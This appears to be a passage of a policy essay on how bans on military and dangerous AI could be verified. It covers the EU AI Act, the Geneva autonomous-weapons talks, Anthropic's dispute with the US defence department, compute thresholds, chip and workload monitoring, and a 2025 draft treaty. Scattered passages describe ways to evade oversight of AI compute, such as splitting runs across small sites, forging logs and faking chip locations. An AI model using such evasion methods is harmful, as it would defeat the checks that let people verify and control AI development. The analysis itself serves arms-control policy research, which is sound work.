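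The EU AI Act has the investigators and judges that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. National authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without notice and buy products under a false identity to test them. Since August 2025 they have been able to fine a company that breaches the prohibitions in Article 5 up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the company can appeal to a court. No authority appears to have announced such a fine. The absence of fines is weak evidence about how well the law works, because the power is little more than a year old and several governments were late in naming the authorities that would use it.

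The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion is itself a purpose test, and it applies before the Act's other purpose tests. A face recognition system that an army shares with the ordinary police should lose the exemption, but the government that runs it holds the evidence and has an incentive to describe its work as national security. The exclusion has a legal basis in the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. As a result, the only one of the four bans with real investigators does not cover the uses that most resemble a weapons programme.

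### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed weapons that choose their own targets since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that they extend through separate agreements on particular weapons. The treaty's last new ban on a kind of weapon, in 1995, covered lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban depends on purpose, but an engineer could largely determine that purpose by examining the laser.

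Talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a working draft that the chair revised from session to session. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human user intervening in those tasks. The draft does not ban all such systems, but it requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which commanders could maintain by limiting the target types, area, duration and scale of an attack.

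An inspector with access to a drone's software could check some of these limits, such as a boundary it may not cross or a time after which it must stop. It is harder to establish whether a person exercised judgement. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system proposed in Gaza before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target. If the report was right, a log would record a human approval for each strike, but governments could still disagree about whether 20 seconds amounted to judgement.

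The approval step may also be only a software setting. A drone that waits for an operator's permission today could attack without it after an update, with no visible change to the drone. An inspector who examined it in peacetime would learn only how its owner had configured it that day. A bomb filled with anthrax was much better evidence, because nobody could make it harmless between inspections with a software update.

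The review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's account, reports that more than 100 states had been pressing for a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. All 128 parties had to agree, and Russia objected. After an all-night session, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations.

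CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, so Russia was not the only obstacle. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

A treaty along these lines would probably have had the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft relied on each state to review its own weapons and gave no outside body the right to inspect them. If the parties later had to judge a complaint by consensus, the accused state could block a decision, just as Russia blocked a negotiation.

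Some countries may act alone. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A national law of this kind could give congressional committees a reason to ask for records, but other governments would still have to take the answers on trust.

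### The US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government published a matching account. The statement is a political commitment and contains no definitions or procedures for complaints or verification.

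To show a breach, an accuser would have to know how a rival's command system would behave in a crisis, which is among the best-kept secrets of any nuclear state. Even complete knowledge of the system might not settle whether there was a breach. Suppose a computer processes the warning data, estimates that an attack is under way and recommends a launch, and a president with about ten minutes to decide accepts. A human made the decision, but the software determined nearly everything he knew when he made it. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States went further than the Lima statement by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decisions as well as to executing them.

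In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the leadership. By most accounts, duty officers in a bunker had to take the last step, so Perimeter would probably satisfy the Lima statement, even though the officers' reasons for launching would have come from machines.

Self-interest is a better reason for confidence that both countries will keep the commitment, since neither president gains by handing the decision to software that might start a nuclear war by mistake. American officials accepted an unverified ban on biological weapons for a similar reason. The reasoning is weaker for a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders, because it might want a system that could retaliate without them. Neither country is known to have accused the other of breaking the commitment.

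### Limits in suppliers' terms

Companies that supply AI models usually prohibit some uses in their terms. How well they can enforce these terms depends partly on where the model runs. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can read requests and cut a customer off. Once a customer has a copy, the supplier must rely on outside information to learn how it is used. In November 2024 Reuters reported, drawing on a published paper, that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted Meta's Llama model for military work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but anyone could download the model, and the company could do little more than say that the use was unauthorised.

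The largest dispute over such terms involves the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for defence customers permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

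In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

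The department held that the commander-in-chief and his officials should decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, but argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The reliability argument is not really about purpose, because it would no longer apply if the models became dependable enough.

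The terms gave Anthropic very little control over how the department used the model. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that they were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, and it could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The version that defence customers used recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The customer would therefore have held the evidence of any breach.

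Anthropic could ask how Claude was being used. One of its executives apparently questioned a software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not establish what the concern was, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. Even so, a department memorandum of 2 March cited the question as one reason for treating the company as a threat. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a party has a recognised right to ask such questions.

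According to an under secretary at the department, Anthropic's representatives said in December that officials who wanted an exception to one of the company's limits would have to call it in real time. Under this arrangement, the supplier would know the purpose of a use before it happened, which no treaty body in this field has ever managed. But an army would understandably not agree to call a contractor during an operation.

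Under the "all lawful uses" clause, the law rather than the supplier determines which purposes are allowed. The department's lawyers would normally be the first to judge what is lawful, as the CIA's lawyers were when the agency built its replica of a Soviet germ bomb.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had wrongly designated it a supply chain risk. Her order blocks the wider boycott but leaves the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The majority thought that the department "had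 ample support" for seeing a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its systems but may not punish contractors for unrelated dealings with the company.

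The case was about whether a supplier may insist on a purpose test and what a government may do to it for insisting. Neither court had to decide whether the department had ever used Claude for a prohibited purpose, or what "lethal autonomous warfare" covers. A company's refusal to sell may matter when only a few companies make the best models. But the department had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal was unlikely to stop the use.

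### "Types and quantities" applied to AI

If a treaty copied Article I and banned AI systems "of types and in quantities" that peaceful purposes could not justify, its drafters would have to decide what "types" and "quantities" refer to.

The natural candidate for "types" is the trained model, a very large set of numbers called weights. The same weights can summarise medical records, write software and pick out vehicles in drone footage, depending on what the user asks, so few models would lack a peaceful use. Even skill at breaking into computers has a protective use, because defenders need to find the same flaws that attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and American agencies discussed with the company how to use it for national purposes.

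Tests of what a model can do would help only a little. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports an argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers questions about biology might be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. A model that could certainly help an attacker might belong to a laboratory that uses it to design vaccines.

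The treaty's approach would work better for some narrow AI systems. A program that only steers a warhead towards a person has hardly any peaceful use, so it is more like a germ bomb than a flask of bacteria. But a general model with written instructions may do part of the same job, and deleting the instructions would remove the evidence of that use.

"Quantities" cannot sensibly refer to model weights. Anyone with one copy can make a thousand at almost no cost, so the number of copies is no evidence of purpose. An AI agreement would have to count computing power instead, meaning the specialised chips that train and run models.

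In the illustration for Iraq's growth medium the likelihood ratio was 100, because hospitals could use only a small, known amount.

Suppose that inspectors find a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips in a rich country that they had given a 10 per cent probability of having a prohibited military programme. Eight in ten rich countries with such a programme might have a cluster of that size, but perhaps seven in ten without a programme would too, because their companies sell AI services. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the probability to about 11 per cent. Doubling the cluster would change little, since a company with more chips can train a larger model or serve more customers. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to satisfy this peaceful demand.

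A quantity can still be informative in an unusual setting. If the same cluster stood on a military base in a country with no AI industry, the two figures might be 0.3 and 0.03, a ratio of 10, and the probability would rise to about 53 per cent. But armies also use computers for logistics, weather forecasts and maintenance, so an inspector would first have to consider how likely those uses were.

Nor would a material balance help much. A modern chip can perform roughly 10^15 calculations a second. If 100,000 of them are busy half the time, they perform about 1.6 × 10^27 in a year:

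100,000 chips × 10^15 per second × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^27

Suppose that adapting an existing model to choose targets takes 10^23 calculations, which is more than many such jobs would need. If the owner could account for 99 per cent of the cluster's work, the unexplained 1 per cent would be 1.6 × 10^25 calculations, or 160 times what the prohibited job needs. A hundred chips could do the job in a little over three weeks. Iraq's excess was large enough to detect despite inexact accounts, but with computing there would usually be no excess to find.

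Most of the AI treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would limit the computing power used to train a model, whatever its purpose.

### Records of use

In other respects AI may be easier to investigate than biology, because using it at scale leaves records. A computer system can store every request, with its time, user and reply, at low cost, whereas a flask of bacteria does not show who has handled it or what experiments they intended. The defence version of Claude already kept risk scores, but its supplier could not see them.

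The data that engineers use to adapt a model can also reveal the model's purpose. Thousands of hours of strike footage, labelled to show which people and vehicles the crews attacked, would be hard to explain as preparation for search and rescue. Plain aerial footage with labelled vehicles would be weaker evidence of a military purpose, since traffic planners and disaster agencies want it too. A government that can get what it needs from an unmodified model would have no adaptation data, so this kind of evidence would not exist.

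Many contracts are too vague to show how an AI system will be used. The defence department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, was to "integrate and optimize" AI capabilities across the department, which could describe targeting or payroll. A later order to connect a model to a particular drone's firing controls would be much more informative.

How strongly an order to use AI in weapons suggests a breach depends on what the treaty bans. Suppose a treaty banned any use of AI in weapons, and investigators would find such an order in 60 per cent of countries that were breaking it and 3 per cent of those that were not, perhaps because a project had been abandoned or a document misread. The likelihood ratio would be 20, and finding an order would raise the probability of a breach from 10 to about 69 per cent. If the treaty banned only weapons without human control, most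 countries with such an order might be acting lawfully. If investigators would find one in half of the compliant countries and still in 60 per cent of those in breach, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability would rise only to about 12 per cent.

The second treaty would need evidence from the weapon's logs. If investigators found strikes with no human approval, and such a finding was 50 times more likely in a country that was breaking the rule than in one that was complying, the probability of a violation would rise from 12 to about 87 per cent. There could still be innocent explanations. A ship's gun may have fired automatically at an incoming missile because no sailor could react in time, or the recording software may have failed. An investigator could check these explanations, whereas a count of chips would not show what to check next.

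An owner can also forge or delete logs, with less effort than Iraq needed to "recreate" its delivery documents. Inspectors in Iraq could check those documents against foreign suppliers' papers. Similar checks are often possible for AI systems, since a cloud company, a software contractor and the model's maker may each hold part of the record, and inconsistencies between them would be a useful lead. If a military ran an openly available model on its own machines, no outside company would hold such records.

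This evidence is useful only to people with the right to see it. Under the EU's AI Act, inspectors can demand a company's records, but the Act excludes purely military systems. Anthropic's terms covered military systems, but the company had no right to the customer's logs. The autonomous weapons draft and the Lima statement gave outsiders no access. A ban on military uses of AI would need inspectors who could read an army's contracts and weapon logs during a war or soon after it. The closest precedent is Iraq, which accepted comparable inspections only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

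## Measurable inputs and mixed rules for an AI agreement

Inspectors would need less access if an agreement limited how much computing went into training a model, because they would not need to know what the model was for. Such a limit, called a compute threshold, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips carry out.

### Counting calculations

The length of a training run follows from four numbers:

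time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × efficiency)

Efficiency is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 a second, at 40 per cent efficiency:

10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

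An inspector can also use the formula to confirm that a company stayed below 10^26 FLOP, without seeing its code or data. If the same cluster had run for only ten days, it could not have exceeded 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP even at full speed.

Governments have already used training-compute thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a since-revoked American executive order that required companies to report large training runs. Neither threshold banned anything, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want one that would halt training. They prefer it to tests of what a model can do because tests can miss unforeseen dangers and because a regulator can act on a compute figure before the model exists.

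### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check that operators use declared chips as stated and that nobody is running large numbers of undeclared chips. The report covers activity that takes thousands of chips for several months. It describes security features inside chips, attached devices that record data traffic or power use, and information from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but the technical methods will probably be easy to get around until researchers have solved a long list of problems.

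Counting chips is the simplest check. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, because a cheater could spread one training run over several smaller sites.

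Electricity use can reveal a large cluster and give a rough estimate of its FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and it found no published study of how often this method raises false alarms. Researchers are now collecting the data such a study would need. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia chips, some of which were secretly training a model while supposedly serving users.

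Workload records allow a more detailed check. A data centre would log what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the logged work, on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre. If an inspector asked, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched the recorded traffic.

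The accuracy these accounts need depends on the threshold. The cluster in the example has 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 69 million of them, or 8 per cent, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.08 per cent. Accounts accurate to 1 per cent would therefore expose the larger run but could easily miss the smaller one.

Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that would avoid some of this accounting. Engineers could link chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. An inspector would only have to check the cables and switches.

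### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed treaty proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the binding limits are on computing.

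| Limit in the draft | Rule | Time on 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | No training above this | 2 years | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model above this | 10 weeks | 42 minutes |
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | 1 week | 4 minutes |

Between 50 and 100 models had passed the highest limit by mid-2025. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in training. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

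Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show a new technical body the code, the data and a FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list.

The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days. If inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

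One clause of the draft infers purpose from a breach of the training limits. Unauthorised AI development that exceeds them "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an accuser would not have to prove what the developer wanted. The technical body may permit larger runs in advance, for example for medical technology, but the clause does not let a developer disprove the assumption afterwards.

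Better methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of calculations, so the draft restricts research as well as computing. It bans research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and allows research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. This raises much the same problem as the "protective" exception in the Biological Weapons Convention, since a better way to train a diagnostic model may also improve general ones. But under the draft, a standing office would decide in advance which research was prohibited and answer researchers' questions, which nobody does for the biological convention.

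The weakest part of the draft is its procedure for suspected cheating. Any inspection of a suspected site would need the unanimous agreement of an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. To compensate, each of the two powers would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body collected. A dispute between them would probably end with each country making its own judgment about compliance.

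### What a count leaves out

Compute thresholds suit an agreement that aims to limit the general abilities of AI, whoever uses them, but they would do little to enforce a ban on military use. A FLOP count does not show what a model is for, and an army could adapt an existing model for targeting without coming near 10^24 FLOP. More broadly, Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may confirm a run stayed under a limit without anybody knowing whether the limit reduces the danger.

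A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years at the lower rate, or after less than fourteen months at the higher rate. Sixteen H100 chips could complete the smaller training run in two years.

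Regulators can lower the threshold, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommended. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less computing than earlier models needed. But each reduction subjects more ordinary users to controls and makes it harder to keep the accounts accurate enough. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The draft agreement includes a research ban for this reason, but the ban is much harder to verify than the limits on chips.

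Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists techniques for staying under a threshold, such as building on a smaller model that is already trained or using much more computing each time the finished model answers. It found that no existing threshold imposes duties for computing used to run a model.

Governments face the same trade-off between what is easy to check and what matters when they decide whether to relax a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that anyone can check whether a fixed expiry date has arrived, but that date may not be when the danger passes. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its view. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely.

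### Thresholds that trigger declarations

An agreement could ban hostile purposes and use compute thresholds only to decide who has to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Its lists determine what governments declare, and a purpose test determines what counts as a weapon. The biological inspection protocol that failed in 2001 would have done much the same. For AI, companies and armies might have to declare every cluster above a certain size and every training run above 10^25 FLOP. An undeclared cluster above that size would be a breach whatever its owner meant to do with it.

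A duty to declare also makes concealment stronger evidence of a prohibited programme. Suppose that after such a rule took effect, inspectors would find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips in 30 per cent of countries with a prohibited military programme and in 1 per cent of the others. Finding one would raise the probability that a country has such a programme from 10 to about 77 per cent. In the earlier illustration, an openly held cluster ten times as large raised it only to about 11 per cent.

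A cheater can avoid declaring a project by keeping its measurable inputs below the threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists had a similar gap, since they did not include the poison used on Alexei Navalny in 2020. The purpose ban would still cover small projects, but investigators would have no declaration to compare with the facts.

### A presumption that the developer can rebut

The EU's AI Act provides an example of a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that follows from a measured fact unless the affected party disproves it. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The cluster in the example could perform that much computation in less than three days. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its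 model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its particular characteristics.

If the Commission rejects the argument, the company has to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as risky, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

This puts the burden of explanation on the company, which knows the most about its model. It is also fair, because size is reasonable evidence of ability and the company only takes on extra duties, with no finding of wrongdoing. Presuming a hostile purpose from model size would be much less fair, since many companies train large models to sell. A treaty should base that presumption on a fact that is rare among innocent parties, such as a hidden cluster. Even then, the accused should have a chance to respond, because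 in the illustration above nearly one in four countries caught with a hidden cluster would have no prohibited military programme. The 2025 draft does not give the accused that chance.

### A duty to explain unusual activity

A treaty could go further and require chip owners to explain anything unusual, such as a month of heavy computing with no matching product. The UN imposed a similar duty on Iraq in 1991. Nuclear inspections are a milder precedent. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty could make the refusal a breach.

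Iraq also shows the danger of this approach, because American officials treated the gap in its accounts as evidence of hidden anthrax. A company that lost its logs in a software failure could face the same suspicion. A treaty could reduce the risk by specifying what counts as a sufficient answer, such as successfully re-running a random sample of the work. It could also treat an unexplained gap as a breach of the duty to keep records, which would justify an inspection but would not count as proof of a weapons programme.

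States have accepted a duty this broad only under pressure. A government with nothing to hide might still refuse to explain what its intelligence agency's computers were doing in a particular month. The 2025 draft partly allows for this by permitting less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, but a government could also hide a prohibited run most easily there.

### Standing investigators

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the biological and chemical weapons conventions with nuclear and export control agreements to find lessons for AI. Its main conclusion is that verification is essential. It argues that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention, while inspections were vital to the chemical and nuclear agreements.

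Iran's case shows that inspectors may need a tip before they can find a breach. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency then inspected and found a violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. When defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Biological Weapons Convention had no agency that could inspect it.

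However, investigators depend on continued access. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Inspectors can also learn too much, and Vaynman and Volpe consider this a particular problem with widespread technologies.

An article in War on the Rocks places the most advanced AI computing between such technologies and ones that are easier to inspect. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, but a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large physical installation that inspectors can find. They can count the chips without learning much about the work, but the more an agreement depends on the purpose of the work, the more of it they have to see.

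### Majority decisions

Wasil and colleagues warn that requiring consensus can paralyse an agreement. Their example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists, and other members have had to agree on new controls outside it. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention's two-thirds rule let its members suspend Syria's rights.

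The United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted about their own AI programmes. Wasil and colleagues suggest permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI countries, alongside broad representation for others. The 2025 draft gives the United States and China complete control, partly so that the rules can change quickly. James Lewis, a former American diplomat, similarly argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Washington research institute CEPA, that every additional participant makes agreement harder and that the United Nations is the wrong place to start.

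A treaty could use different voting rules for different decisions. Starting an investigation does less harm than condemning a state, so it could require fewer votes. If the draft's two-member council adopted the chemical convention's rule, an inspection would go ahead unless both members voted to stop it, so neither could block one alone. Finding a breach could still require a large majority of all the parties. The chemical convention's challenge inspections have never been used, which suggests that easier voting may not be enough to make governments use the procedure.

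### Bans on observable acts

Another approach is to ban something that outsiders can see. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, so they could judge compliance by measuring a test's yield instead of arguing about its purpose.

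For AI, the equivalent might be a ban on releasing a powerful model before outsiders have tested it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a similar rule requiring a developer, before deploying a model widely, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but inspectors would still need to confirm that it was the same model that passed the tests. Scher and Thiergart also regard the science of such tests as immature.

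A release rule would not cover a government that kept its best model for its own use, or stop a military from misusing a model that had passed every test. A ban on a hostile act, such as an AI-run cyberattack on hospitals, would cover both cases. The purpose of the act would usually be obvious, as in the Syrian attacks, but investigators would have to establish who was responsible, and the harm would already have happened.

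### The case for a purpose ban alone

NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) draws a more favourable lesson from the Biological Weapons Convention, calling its definition "resilient and adaptable" to technological change. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) report that the ban on blinding lasers, which sets no limit on a laser's power, has held. In their view, simple and complete bans have generally fared better in war than rules with exceptions, partly because they help to stigmatise the weapon. They also think that an agreement's legal status matters little compared with the fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind.

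Lamberth and Scharre count the biological ban as a success, whereas Wasil and colleagues treat it as a warning. The two assessments mostly concern different things, the use of biological weapons and their possession. States have rarely used them since 1975, which supports the first view, but the Soviet Union made and stored them on an enormous scale, which supports the second. A norm against use can work without inspectors because an attack may become known and the victim may respond, but a norm against possession gives states little assurance if they cannot see what their rivals hold.

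The case for relying on a norm is weaker for AI. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge that arms control succeeds mostly with weapons of limited value, and armies expect a great deal from AI. They also doubt that a ban on all military AI could work, because the term is vague and the technology is widespread. A ban on one abhorrent use would be more promising. It could take effect without waiting for new chips or sensors, and it would not become outdated when training became cheaper.

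Broad wording has drawbacks even in biology. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that the convention's broad wording has helped it outlast scientific change, but that this wording is strained now that a weapon may be a combination of data, design tools and laboratory steps.

### Accusations as a weapon

Governments could accuse one another of breaking any of these rules. A claim that a rival has 20,000 undeclared chips at a named site is specific enough for an inspector to refute, unlike Russia's claims about the purpose of Ukrainian laboratories. A government making a false accusation would therefore prefer to cite the vaguer parts of an agreement, such as the 2025 draft's ban on research that advances towards superintelligence.

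A false accusation could have severe consequences under that draft. A party with "credible evidence" of prohibited work could take "protective actions" against any country, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The draft intends these as a last resort and forbids using them as a pretext for annexation or regime change. The executive council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Russia used its accusations against Ukraine to justify a war that the biological convention did not authorise, whereas the draft would have given such an accuser a legal argument.

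Evidence can also mislead a sincere accuser. Lewis recalls the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link to weapons production. Requiring independent investigators to report before anyone may use force would reduce both dangers, though it would also give a real violator more time.

States can manipulate numerical limits while negotiating them. According to Lewis, China used to propose thresholds in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not its own. He thinks that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set durable thresholds and that calls for an AI treaty are premature. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would also favour some countries, namely those whose engineers can build more capable systems with the same computing power. But negotiators can see this kind of bias in the text before anyone signs, whereas a biased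 judgment about purpose comes later, after a state has been accused.
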